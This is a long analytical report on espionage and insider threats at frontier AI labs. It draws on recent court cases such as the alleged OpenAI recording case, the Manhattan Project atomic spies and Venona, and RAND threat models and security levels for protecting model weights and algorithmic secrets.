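On 24 November, Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. Alfozan was to put up $500,000, with three old friends guaranteeing the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He has to wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said. The Jerusalem Post overstated Tse's point by reporting that prosecutors had presented no proof of ties to the Saudi government. They had presented evidence of contacts, but not that Alfozan was spying for anyone.

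Prosecutors asked a court the next day to revoke the release. They argued that Alfozan had as much reason to flee as when Tse first detained him, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. A hearing was scheduled for 3 December. Prosecutors also made new allegations in their motion, according to Focal News. They said that at least one recording involved representatives of a foreign government, that Alfozan had AI-generated transcripts of some recordings, which he had sorted by date and content, and that he had been in touch with Saudi Arabia's communications and technology ministry. His lawyer said that he was complying with every condition of his release.

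### What the recordings could prove

The two sides' statements conflict less than they seem to. Prosecutors can have dozens of secret recordings and still lack a trade-secret theft case, because they would need to identify particular secrets and show that Alfozan intended someone to profit from them. His contacts with Saudi officials would not make him a foreign agent unless he had agreed to act for them.

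If the files and transcripts are as prosecutors describe, the evidence that Alfozan recorded meetings is probably strong, though no jury has heard it yet. The evidence of his motive is much weaker. Prosecutors wrote in October that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. Personal gain is easy to imagine, since he was a venture partner at a Saudi investment firm and an investor who knew OpenAI's plans could make money from them. He might also have wanted to impress a future employer.

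The messages from the Saudi royal fit legitimate recruitment at least as well as espionage. Saudi Arabia is spending heavily on AI and openly recruits engineers abroad, and a Saudi engineer at OpenAI is an obvious candidate. Repeatedly urging Alfozan to leave OpenAI would also have made little sense if the royal had wanted a source there. This assessment would change considerably with evidence that the royal asked for information about OpenAI or that Alfozan sent a recording or transcript to a Saudi official.

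### The Saudi agent at Twitter

Prosecutors used evidence of that kind to convict Ahmad Abouammo, who managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East. In 2019 federal prosecutors in San Francisco charged Abouammo, Twitter engineer Ali Alzabarah and a third man, Ahmed Almutairi, with acting as illegal Saudi agents (Department of Justice, *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*). Prosecutors alleged that the two employees had looked up private information about Twitter users, including critics of the Saudi government, and passed it to Saudi officials.

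The main charge was acting in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control without notifying the Attorney General. US law makes this a crime, with exceptions for diplomats and a few others. The charge depends on the person's relationship with the government, not on trade secrets, so the information can be as simple as an email address.

Prosecutors could document that relationship. In December 2014 Abouammo met a senior aide to Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince, in London and received a luxury watch. Soon afterwards he began looking up the contact details for an anonymous account that criticised the royal family. The aide then paid him at least $300,000, much of it through a Lebanese bank account in a relative's name. When FBI agents asked about the money in 2018, Abouammo gave them a false invoice to make a payment look like consulting income. The Department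 of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* describes the resulting obstruction charge.

His lawyers argued that he was only doing his job, which included keeping important users happy. That might explain a friendly relationship with a Saudi official, but it does not explain a hidden bank account or a forged invoice. On 9 August 2022 a jury convicted him of acting as a foreign agent, money laundering, falsifying records and some of the fraud charges. It acquitted him of several others, so it does not seem to have accepted the prosecution's case uncritically.

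A judge sentenced Abouammo to three and a half years in prison. In December 2024 an appeals court upheld his convictions but ordered a new sentencing. The Supreme Court later agreed to hear his challenge to the false-records conviction. The challenge was about where prosecutors could try him on that charge, not about the jury's finding that he had worked for Saudi Arabia.

The payments seem to have made the biggest difference, because they connected a named official to Abouammo around the time of the searches. Prosecutors have not publicly described any payment for information in Alfozan's case, or any request from an official for something inside OpenAI. The type of information also helped, because few people besides the Saudi government would pay to identify an anonymous Saudi dissident. A recording of OpenAI's executives would interest investors, competitors and many governments, so a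 jury could infer less from the recordings alone about whom they were meant for.

Alzabarah was probably the more productive source, if the charges are true. Prosecutors allege that he accessed the data of more than 6,000 users in 2015. Twitter confronted and suspended him that December, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. He has never stood trial. His escape shows why a company might want to agree with the FBI on when to dismiss an employee, as OpenAI did. It may also help explain why prosecutors in the same office are so determined to keep Alfozan in custody.

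### Chip secrets and Iran, Japan and Russia

Three other recent cases involve secrets about chips. In February 2026, federal prosecutors in California charged three engineers of Iranian origin, two sisters and one sister's husband, with stealing secrets from Google and other technology companies. The secrets concerned the security of processors for phones and other devices. Prosecutors say one of the sisters moved hundreds of files out of Google through a messaging service. Google's security systems detected the activity in 2023, and the company cut off her access. She then allegedly signed a statement falsely claiming that she had not shared anything confidential.

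They also say that she later photographed her husband's work screen about two dozen times the night before the couple travelled to Iran, and that someone opened the pictures on her device there. Photographing a screen leaves no record of a file transfer, so this method would probably have evaded the monitoring that caught her earlier.

The defendants are charged with trade-secret theft, conspiracy and obstruction of justice, not economic espionage. Opening a file in Iran does not show that the Iranian government received it or that anyone intended the government to have it. The defendants can contest these accusations, and such cases move slowly. Ding's trial, for example, began almost two years after his first indictment.

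In Taiwan, prosecutors charged three engineers in August 2025 over secrets from the chipmaker TSMC. They said a former TSMC employee had moved to Tokyo Electron, a Japanese supplier of chipmaking machines, and persuaded two former colleagues to let him photograph technical documents about TSMC's most advanced production process. He allegedly wanted to help his new employer win more of TSMC's business. Prosecutors requested sentences of up to 14 years. In December 2025 they also charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary with failing to prevent the theft. The alleged beneficiary was a private company from a friendly country, and there was no claim that Japan's government was involved.

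The Dutch case did lead to a conviction at trial. In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian engineer to three years in prison. He had worked for ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, and NXP, a chipmaker. The court found that he had copied files and shared information with a contact in Russia, in breach of European Union sanctions. Under sanctions law, prosecutors could focus on what he sent and where it went, without having to prove that he was a spy.

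### What allied laws reach

The Taiwanese and Dutch prosecutors had an easier task than the Americans who accused Ding of economic espionage, partly because Taiwan and the Netherlands have laws they could use that don't require proof of service to a foreign government. Other countries' laws on stolen technology differ in how close a link to a government they require.

| Law | Link to a foreign government | Maximum prison term |
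|---|---|---|
| US economic espionage law | The thief intends or knows that the government will benefit | 15 years |
| US foreign-agent law | The person acts under the government's direction or control, without notifying the Attorney General | 10 years |
| UK National Security Act 2023, trade-secrets offence | The person acts for the government and knows, or ought to know, that this is so; or intends to benefit it | 14 years |
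| Australian Criminal Code, trade-secrets offence | The thief works for or with the government, or under its direction, funding or supervision | 15 years |
| Taiwan's National Security Act, taking core technology for use abroad | None | 10 years in most cases |

British law makes it easier than American law to prosecute someone who avoids asking questions. Suppose an engineer sells a training method to a "consultant" who pays in cash and asks about military uses. British prosecutors could argue that the engineer ought to have realised the buyer worked for a foreign government. American prosecutors would have to persuade a jury that the engineer knew or intended it, although juries can sometimes infer knowledge from deliberate blindness.

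The same British Act makes it a crime to do anything intended to help a foreign intelligence service with its activities concerning the United Kingdom. This applies even if the help involves no secret and the service didn't ask for it. A volunteer who sent Russian intelligence a list of AISI's staff could be guilty. The US foreign-agent law would be hard to apply to a volunteer whom no official directed or controlled.

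Taiwan's law would have suited the facts of the Ding case best. It covers taking technology in officially listed key fields with intent to use it abroad, so prosecutors do not have to establish whether a start-up served the state. The United States can also punish such a thief for ordinary trade-secret theft, but Ding was sentenced to less than a year, while the Taiwanese offence carries a minimum of three years.

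In May 2025, after the Rotterdam engineer's crimes, the Netherlands widened its espionage law to cover people who pass sensitive information to a foreign government, even when the information is not a state secret. Business secrets can count as sensitive information if sharing them endangers important national interests.

Broader laws, which let a court convict someone for what they ought to have known, give researchers with ordinary contacts abroad more reason to worry about a misunderstanding. They also would not have helped much with some of the American cases. Ding would have had a good defence to the British trade-secrets charge, largely for the reasons that led the judge to acquit him of economic espionage. British law mostly protects British secrets, so it could cover a theft at Google DeepMind's London headquarters, but generally not a theft in San Francisco from an American company.

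### Who ends up in court

Before a case appears in court records, someone has to notice the theft, the company usually has to report it, and the government has to identify a suspect it can arrest and be willing to prosecute in public. Each of these requirements keeps some kinds of insider out of the records.

Careless insiders are more likely to be noticed. Ding was one example, and Alfozan allegedly left a recorder in a bag with his own wallet. An insider who memorised a training method and described it to a foreign official over dinner would leave far less evidence. Court records therefore contain a good deal about copied files and hidden devices but very little about conversations.

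Companies may prefer to dismiss a suspect quietly. Instead of holding a trial, a government can watch a suspected spy to learn who else is involved, feed them false information, refuse them a visa or complain privately to the country they work for. A trial may force the government to reveal how it learned of the spying, and prosecutors sometimes drop or reduce charges to avoid that. The cases that reach court are therefore likely to be those that can be proved with ordinary evidence, such as camera footage or bank records. Relations with the other country can also affect the decision to prosecute, especially if that country is friendly.

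Prosecutions also reflect where investigators look. If two equally large groups of employees spy at the same rate, but investigators watch one group more closely and are four times as likely to catch a spy in it, about 80% of the people caught will come from that group. Someone who then used the court records to decide whom to watch would keep watching the same group more closely, and the records would seem to justify it. The number of Chinese, Iranian and Saudi defendants is therefore a poor guide to how likely employees from those countries are to spy.

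Counting cases by offence is misleading as well. A search for convictions under the US economic espionage law would miss the Dutch case and Abouammo, even though a jury found that he was working for a foreign government. It would have included Ding until August 2026.

Finally, trials come long after the spying. Abouammo received his watch in December 2014, and the jury convicted him nearly eight years later. If someone is spying on a frontier lab today and investigators eventually catch them, the public may not see the evidence until the 2030s.

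## Opened archives: atomic spies and the break in nuclear sharing with Britain

Several people who worked on the atomic bomb during the Second World War passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. One of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, belonged to the British team. Police arrested him in 1950, while the United States was considering whether to resume sharing nuclear secrets with Britain. Historians can now read most of the American and British files on these events, and some Soviet ones, so they can study what the spies took and how their exposure affected the American-British alliance.

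The US Army developed the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project, with British and Canadian help. The project's main design laboratory was at Los Alamos, New Mexico.

### Fuchs, Hall and Nunn May

Fuchs was a German communist who fled to Britain in 1933 and joined the British bomb project in 1941. *'What did you do to them Klaus?'* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) describes how he got his security clearance despite MI5's concerns, after Rudolf Peierls, the physicist who recruited him, vouched for him. Later in 1941, Fuchs offered his services to Soviet intelligence.

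From August 1944, Fuchs worked at Los Alamos on implosion, which sets off a plutonium bomb by using explosives to squeeze the plutonium evenly from all sides. He gave the Soviet Union a sketch of the bomb with its main dimensions, the amount of plutonium or uranium needed for a chain reaction, and details of a process for enriching uranium. He also supplied approximate American production rates, from which Moscow could estimate how many bombs the United States had. He kept spying after returning to Britain in 1946 to work at Harwell, its atomic research centre, and stopped in early 1949.

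MI5 watched Fuchs for several months from January 1947, but he had temporarily broken off contact with his Soviet handlers, according to Kassimeris and Price. That November he was back in the United States for meetings at the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran American nuclear work after the war. Secretary of State Dean Acheson wrote in a 1950 note, held in the Truman Library, that nobody informed the FBI and that the commission accepted Fuchs on the basis of letters he presented. In effect, the Americans were relying on British checks that had already failed.

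Theodore Hall, an American, was the youngest physicist on the Manhattan Project. In 1944, aged 19, he approached a Soviet representative in New York and volunteered to spy. He passed on methods of enriching uranium and an account of the implosion bomb. This account was valuable even where it repeated what Fuchs had said, because Soviet officials worried that the FBI might be feeding them false designs.

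Alan Nunn May, a British physicist and communist, worked on the Canadian part of the project. He gave the Soviet Union a speck of enriched uranium and information about a Canadian reactor, which together were probably worth much less than a bomb design. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, exposed him by defecting in September 1945 with 109 documents. Nunn May confessed in February 1946 and received a ten-year prison sentence that May.

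Neither vetting nor laboratory security caught any of the three. A defector gave Nunn May away, and decrypted Soviet telegrams identified the other two.

### Venona, and why Hall was never prosecuted

In February 1943 the US Army began studying Soviet diplomatic telegrams it had collected since 1939. The programme, later called Venona, ran until 1980. NSA's *Venona Story* explains how the codebreakers broke the encryption.

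A Soviet cipher clerk replaced each word or phrase with a number from a codebook, then added random numbers from a pad that only the sender and the recipient had. Nobody can break this system if each page of the pad is used only once, but the Soviet centre that made the pads apparently reused some pages. If the same page of random numbers, *k*, hid two coded messages, *a* and *b*, subtracting one intercepted telegram from the other cancels out the random numbers: (*a* + *k*) − (*b* + *k*) = *a* − *b*. The result is still hard to read, but it has patterns that an analyst can work on. The Americans then had to reconstruct the codebook, mostly without having seen a copy.

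The codebreakers never read a telegram at the time it was sent. In 1946 they were working on messages from 1944. They eventually read, in whole or in part, 49% of the telegrams that the New York office of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, sent to Moscow in 1944, but only 1.8% of those it sent in 1942. A spy who was active mainly in 1942 therefore had a good chance of escaping notice.

By the summer of 1949 the telegrams had led investigators to Fuchs. MI5 opened his letters and tapped his telephone from July, but found nothing incriminating. It also could not use Venona in court without revealing that the codes had been broken (MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* describes this problem). It therefore needed a confession. William Skardon, an MI5 interrogator, spent several meetings winning Fuchs's trust. Fuchs denied spying in December, then confessed on 24 January 1950. On 1 March, after a trial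 of about 90 minutes, a judge gave him the maximum sentence of 14 years.

One of the decrypted telegrams contained Hall's real name. But when the FBI questioned him in 1951, he admitted nothing, and the government would not reveal Venona to convict him. Hall stayed free while Fuchs was sentenced to 14 years, mainly because Fuchs confessed. Hall later moved to England and died there in 1999. According to the Washington Examiner's *OUTED FROM THE COLD*, scores of other spies escaped prosecution because officials put the secrecy of Venona first.

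Officials failed to keep the codebreaking secret from the KGB. Bill Weisband, a Soviet agent, worked among the codebreakers, and Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who was also spying for Moscow, received summaries of the translations. The KGB could not take back its old telegrams, but it knew that the Americans were reading some of them. The public did not see the first translations until July 1995, though the London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs* had already described the message that implicated Fuchs.

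### How much time the spies saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a copy of the American plutonium bomb, on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. David Holloway, in his history *Stalin and the Bomb*, thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, which would mean the intelligence saved two or three years. He thinks it saved no more than that because Soviet physicists were already very good and had made considerable progress on chain reactions before the German invasion interrupted their work.

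Other estimates are both lower and higher. Earl Long, a chemist who had worked with Fuchs, told reporters that Fuchs knew enough to save the Soviets a year (*OFFICIAL U.S. DISCUSSIONS*, *Press*, New Zealand, 1950). Fuchs told interrogators that he had saved them at least one year and perhaps several. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) mentioned estimates of about two years. A former Los Alamos scientist, writing for the Hoover Institution, allowed for a range of three to twenty years.

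Twenty years is hard to believe. Soviet physicists later worked out a successful hydrogen bomb design themselves. Fuchs could not have given it to them, because he was already in prison when the Americans found theirs in 1951.

The historian Michael Gordin doubts that the spying necessarily saved any time. Soviet scientists laboriously checked and adapted what the spies sent, and Lavrenti Beria, who ran the project, trusted neither the spies nor his own scientists. He used the stolen information largely to check the scientists' work, and most of them did not know it existed. Gordin accepts, though, that the spying spared the Soviets a lot of uncertainty.

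Uranium is another reason for caution. A country needs both a working design and enough nuclear fuel, and whichever takes longer determines when it gets a bomb. If the Soviet Union was waiting for uranium, having the design early would have helped only a little. But the spies also helped with the fuel problem. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's high-grade uranium ore, and the poorer ore left to the Soviet Union was better suited to making plutonium than to enriching uranium. The simplest type of bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another, does not work with plutonium, so the stolen implosion design was the one the Soviet Union most needed.

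It seems most plausible that the spies saved the Soviet bomb project one to three years, though this can't be tested. Even a short saving may have been important. Stalin refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950. Some historians think this was partly because he expected his new bomb to deter the Americans.

### Britain loses access before anyone suspects Fuchs

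Britain began serious work on a bomb before the United States did, and its research helped persuade the Americans that one was possible. In the Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to combine their countries' efforts. Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* quotes the main terms. Scientists working on the same part of the research would exchange information freely, but sharing information about large plants would need case-by-case approval. The American president would decide what commercial benefits Britain could have after the war. Neither country could pass information to a third without the other's consent, a rule close to modern originator control.

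In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat. In November 1945 their successors, Truman and Attlee, signed a statement with Canada's prime minister calling for "full and effective cooperation". Within months Truman and Attlee disagreed about what that meant. Britain wanted help building reactors to make plutonium, but Truman said he had promised only to share basic science.

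Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, gives several reasons for the American reluctance. Officials did not want plutonium plants in a country as exposed to attack as Britain. They also feared that a new agreement would have to be registered with the United Nations, where it might upset negotiations over international control of the atom. He does not list spying as a reason.

Meanwhile, Congress was writing the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act after the senator who introduced it in December 1945. The Act ended most nuclear sharing with other countries, including Britain. The Nunn May case became public during the debate and probably made strict secrecy more popular, but many members already wanted to keep what they saw as an American monopoly. The Act broke a promise made to Britain in the Quebec Agreement, partly because wartime leaders had kept the agreement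 secret and most members did not know it existed.

Truman signed the Act on 1 August 1946, the month Fuchs returned to Britain. Fuchs then gave classified American information to British scientists as well as to the Soviet Union, so the law initially did less to keep that information from either country than Congress intended.

Sharing resumed on a small scale when Britain had uranium ore to trade. By 1947 it had stockpiled more than it needed, while the United States was running short. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947) list getting more ore for the United States and clearing up misunderstandings among the aims of new negotiations. A deal of 7 January 1948, known as the Modus Vivendi, replaced the Quebec Agreement. It gave the United States most of the available ore, and the countries agreed to exchange information in nine areas.

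A broader arrangement looked possible in 1949. In March, the British ambassador, Oliver Franks, said at least half a dozen American sources had told him Washington might soon be ready for wide-ranging talks, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1949). In May, the department's *A Program for Tripartite Negotiations* (1949) proposed consulting congressional leaders and then holding talks with Britain and Canada.

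Congress was already hostile to sharing nuclear information with Britain six months before the public heard of Fuchs. *The Cold War & Its Origins, 1917–1960* recounts how Senator William Knowland threatened "intense" opposition if Britain received any information without congressional approval. On 26 July, after a meeting behind drawn blinds in the Capitol, Acheson assured Congress that allies would get no weapons information without its full knowledge.

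### The arrest and the long repair

The talks still continued. *Memorandum of Conversation* (Webb, 1949) records an agreement with Franks to resume them on 28 November. Police arrested Fuchs on 2 February 1950, and the news broke the next day. Press reported that Senator Eugene Milliken said Congress would have to take an inventory "to see if we have any secrets left", and that other members predicted new opposition to sharing with Britain and Canada. The plans for a closely integrated programme collapsed. *What's The Context?* (Bennett, 2020) describes the case as a shock to already strained atomic cooperation.

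Congress had made the break with Britain law three and a half years before Fuchs was arrested, so he did not cause it, but his arrest ruined an attempt to repair it. How much Britain lost depends on whether the attempt would have succeeded, and the fight in Congress the previous July suggests that it might well have produced only a limited deal. In a history of the relationship that he seems to have written for a 1953 summit, Arneson blamed the 1946 Act for American restrictiveness and did not mention Fuchs. His subject was the formal agreements, so the omission does not prove that the spying was unimportant, but officials would have needed Congress to loosen the law even without a scandal.

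The case also affected American weapons policy. Fuchs had attended a 1946 conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos, so the Americans had to assume that Moscow knew what was discussed there. Four days after Fuchs signed his confession, Truman ordered work on the bomb to continue. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) leaves open whether the confession influenced this order, but says that the spying revelations definitely influenced his next order.

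According to a record by the diplomat Philip Jessup, Truman promised Attlee in December 1950 that the United States would consult Britain before using the bomb, but refused to put the promise in writing. Jessup's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that the British foreign secretary, Herbert Morrison, was still seeking assurances about consultation in 1951.

Full sharing returned with the Mutual Defence Agreement, which the two countries signed on 3 July 1958 and which allowed them to exchange nuclear materials, technology and information. Britain had introduced "positive vetting", a more intrusive background check for people in atomic work, partly to reassure the Americans, but that was years earlier. More recently, the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite in October 1957, and Britain had successfully tested a hydrogen bomb that November. Britain seems to have regained access mainly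 because it had become a more useful partner and withholding the secrets from it had become rather pointless.

### How far the comparison with AI labs holds

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, complains in Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* that AI labs compare their security with that of ordinary start-ups rather than major defence projects. Others are more doubtful about using defence projects as a model. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes the Manhattan Project's separated working groups, government housing and monitored communications, and asks whether anything similar is feasible for AI. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, warns other sciences against copying it too readily, because secrecy rules are hard to remove and may not stop a technology from spreading.

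Los Alamos is not a very encouraging model. Its security was much tighter than a private company could impose, yet at least four Soviet spies worked there. Wellerstein points out that its security staff concentrated more on preventing careless talk and keeping the project secret from enemies, Congress and the public than on finding disloyal scientists. An AI lab that adopted the fences and censorship without good counterintelligence could repeat this mistake.

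The difference between a state project and private firms is also shrinking. The US national laboratories, including Los Alamos, now work with frontier AI companies, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*. But most AI researchers are still private employees who can resign and join a competitor, which a physicist at wartime Los Alamos could not do.

Money is probably a stronger motive for spies in AI than it was for the atomic spies, who mostly acted out of conviction, although Fuchs later accepted some KGB money. Communism no longer attracts many Western scientists, and Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, evidently wanted to get rich. But Hall thought it dangerous for one country alone to have such a weapon, and Fuchs told Peierls that atomic knowledge "should not be the private property of any one country". An AI researcher who distrusts a single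 company or government with very powerful models could reason the same way, and a search for unexplained income would not find them.

Governments can restrict computer chips, as they can uranium, and in both cases stolen knowledge can help a rival make do with less or worse material. Algorithmic secrets therefore fit the atomic comparison fairly well. Model weights do not, because they are a finished product, whereas the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and make plutonium after it received the bomb design.

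Atomic and AI secrets are similar in size. Soviet spies passed on about 10,000 pages from the Manhattan Project, while prosecutors say that Ding alone copied about 14,000. Some of the most valuable atomic facts were short enough for a spy to memorise, such as the Americans' unexpected discovery in 1944 that plutonium would not work in the simpler bomb. But atomic secrets stayed useful for longer. Wellerstein thinks secrecy makes most sense when others are unlikely to discover the same thing independently. Competing AI labs often make the same discoveries.

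Both projects also depended on foreigners. Senator John Bricker said Fuchs's arrest confirmed that he had been right to oppose using foreign scientists on atomic work. But of the four known spies at Los Alamos, only Fuchs was foreign-born. A ban on foreign scientists would not have kept out the other three, and it would have excluded Peierls, who in 1940 had helped show that a bomb needed only a few kilograms of uranium.

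### What the archives added, and when

A historian with only the court records would know about Fuchs and Nunn May, but not Hall. Trials also show little of what happens to a secret after it leaves the country. Only Soviet files revealed how Beria used the stolen material. Diplomatic files show that the break with Britain began before Fuchs's arrest, though someone who knew only the date of the arrest could easily have blamed him for all of it.

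This knowledge became public very slowly. The public learned about Nunn May within about a year of his spying, and about Fuchs some eight years after he began. The Venona translations that exposed Hall came out 51 years after he volunteered. According to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019), historians identified another Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019, 75 years after he started passing on bomb secrets.

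The files are still incomplete. Historians know many KGB documents only through notes that Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, took in its archive. Soviet military intelligence, which first recruited Fuchs, has opened much less of its own. According to the NSA, Soviet telegrams describe several hundred people in the United States as agents or contacts, and many of them remain unidentified.

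## Expert judgement: agency warnings and threat models

Archives open decades too late to help protect labs today, so labs and governments rely on warnings from intelligence agencies, which know of secret cases, and on threat models. In a threat model, security specialists list the ways an attacker might succeed and judge how feasible each one is. No agency appears to have published an estimate of how many foreign agents work at frontier AI labs, so this evidence is mostly about attackers' methods.

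### How agencies describe recruitment

In November 2025, MI5 warned British members of parliament that Chinese intelligence was approaching them through LinkedIn. The Speaker of the House of Commons, Lindsay Hoyle, told them that the recruiters wanted to collect information and prepare for long-term relationships, according to PBS's *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns*. MI5 named two profiles, Amanda Qiu and Shirly Shen, and said there were others like them. The Chinese embassy in London called the allegations "pure fabrication".

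The recruiters typically offer a job interview or commission a report, and use a cover company to hide their employer. MI5 told politicians and their staff to be wary of free trips to China and consultancy fees in cryptocurrency, according to NDTV's *MI5 warns UK lawmakers of Chinese spies posing as headhunters on LinkedIn*. Sales reports in *MI5 warns Chinese spies using LinkedIn and job sites to target UK* that MI5 and its Five Eyes partners have also warned British officials and soldiers about fake analyst jobs on LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork.

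The FBI describes much the same approach to company employees. In a 2026 video, its counterintelligence chief, Roman Rozhavsky, said that foreign officers use AI-generated personas and online consulting firms. They may first ask for something harmless, such as a research paper, and later for company secrets. A summary of the video by the law firm Steptoe, which sells advice on protecting trade secrets, gives no cases or numbers.

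There is good evidence that spies use fake consultancies. Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean, pleaded guilty in Washington in 2020 to acting as an illegal agent of China. He had advertised jobs at a fake consultancy and received more than 400 CVs, mostly from American military and government staff with security clearances. He also paid Americans to write reports for his Chinese handlers.

MI5's head, Ken McCallum, said in 2023 that Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. An approach can be a single message, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people agreed to help. The public warnings don't describe a case at a frontier AI lab. But AI researchers are plausible targets for this method because companies and investors often pay them for advice, so a request for a short paper on efficient training would not look strange.

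The cases supporting other methods are weaker or less relevant. The FBI has warned for years about Chinese talent programmes, but joining one is not in itself a crime in the United States. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, copied the company's files months before he prepared his application to a talent programme, and there is no public evidence that anyone used the programme to recruit him.

At least one case of pressure through relatives has been proven, though its purpose was not to recruit a spy. In 2023 a New York jury convicted three men over a Chinese campaign to force a former official to return home. The organisers brought his elderly father to New Jersey to persuade him. President Trump later pardoned one of the three. An employee whose parents are under threat has a strong reason to keep quiet, so the lack of public cases at technology companies is only weak evidence that such pressure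 doesn't happen there.

The best-documented method is remote work under a false identity. Rozhavsky described foreign workers who use stolen American identities, and accomplices in the United States who provide computers to disguise the workers' location. North Korea has done this on a large scale. In July 2025 a court sentenced Christina Chapman, who kept such computers at her home in Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. Her scheme placed workers at more than 300 American companies.

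These workers mainly wanted to earn money for the North Korean government, but some also took secrets. In June 2025 the Department of Justice said that one group had obtained export-controlled data from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. A frontier lab would probably notice a researcher who never appeared in person, but it might be less careful about a contractor who maintains its internal software.

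### RAND's list of attack routes

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out the threat model that a lot of later work builds on. Sella Nevo and five colleagues interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security, and four more had worked at frontier labs. Six worked on information security for national security agencies, six were prominent in the security industry, and only two specialised in insider threats.

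The researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups, ranging from exploiting unpatched software to sending soldiers to seize a data centre. They included a method if they found a real example of it, if several experts vouched for secret examples, or if most experts who commented thought it was likely to emerge.

Five of the routes involve recruiting or manipulating people. An attacker can persuade or bribe an employee, threaten one, or place a trained candidate in the company. It can also pay the company's executives to cooperate, or gain power over the company, for instance by investing and then pushing for a partnership that gives the investor access. Insiders can also use many of the other 33 routes. An employee might find a forgotten, poorly protected copy of the weights, or plug a device into a computer that an outsider couldn't reach.

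RAND also points out that recruiters can hide whom they work for and invent a story to suit the employee's beliefs. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might leak a training method to a person posing as a safety campaigner, and someone who dislikes corporate secrecy might talk to a supposed journalist. Loyalty to one's country therefore protects less than one might expect, because an employee who would never knowingly help China or Russia could still do so unwittingly.

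The study's historical examples show that a route exists, but not how common it is, and some are weaker than they look. One of its examples of a planted candidate is Hanjuan Jin, a Motorola engineer accused of sending confidential material to China. In 2012 a judge convicted her of trade-secret theft but acquitted her of economic espionage, and Ding's case later had a similar outcome. Jin's case is therefore poor evidence that a government placed her at Motorola.

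The researchers scored how feasible each route was for five kinds of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and the researchers combined the comments into a rough consensus rather than a mathematical average. They assumed that the target was an ordinary technology company with basic security, so a 5 for bribery would not mean that bribery usually works at a lab with strong defences.

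### Where insiders enter the security levels

For each kind of attacker, the study defines a security level (SL) that should usually stop it. The table gives the rough limits of each attacker's resources and some of the defences that are relevant to insiders. Each level includes the defences of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Their resources | Defences relevant to insiders |
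|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, $1,000 | Basic security training, access limited by job |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate efforts | One skilled person for several weeks, $10,000 | Logs of sensitive activity, weights kept off laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals for several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Insider-threat programme, fewer people with access, software that makes weights hard to copy |
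| SL4 | Most operations by leading intelligence services | 100 specialists for a year, $10 million | Tests of employees' integrity, bans on unauthorised devices, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists for years, $1 billion | Supervised access for everyone, weights on a fully isolated network |

RAND's security levels first cover insiders at SL3. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that companies had not reached that level. RAND warns that insiders are among the biggest risks to a system that has only reached SL2. It groups them with criminal syndicates because defending against either costs about the same, although some of the defences differ.

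This grouping can be misleading for espionage. The insider at SL3 is someone like a disgruntled employee acting alone. A foreign agent may have the same access but also get training, money and hacking tools from an intelligence service, which makes the threat closer to SL4 or SL5. A lab could truthfully say it had reached SL3 and still have little protection against an employee backed by a government.

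The experts mostly agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 defences would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said a lab could not secure the weights without cutting the number to the low tens, and others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require government help.

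### Protecting what people know

The 2024 study covered only weights. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended it to algorithmic secrets, using a workshop and questionnaires from May 2025. Twenty experts took part, half of them in person, and eight people gave follow-up interviews.

The new list has 44 routes. The additions include former employees, elicitation (drawing secrets out of people in conversation), and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Participants consistently ranked recruitment and elicitation as the most serious group of threats. They also thought even an amateur could exploit a former employee or an exposed password, because these routes depend more on the lab's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

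The scores look more precise than they are. Participants answered yes or no to whether each attack was feasible, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score therefore seems to mean that most participants thought the attack could work, not that they thought it usually would. Three of the twenty participants had expertise in human-intelligence attacks, and only one had expertise in AI research.

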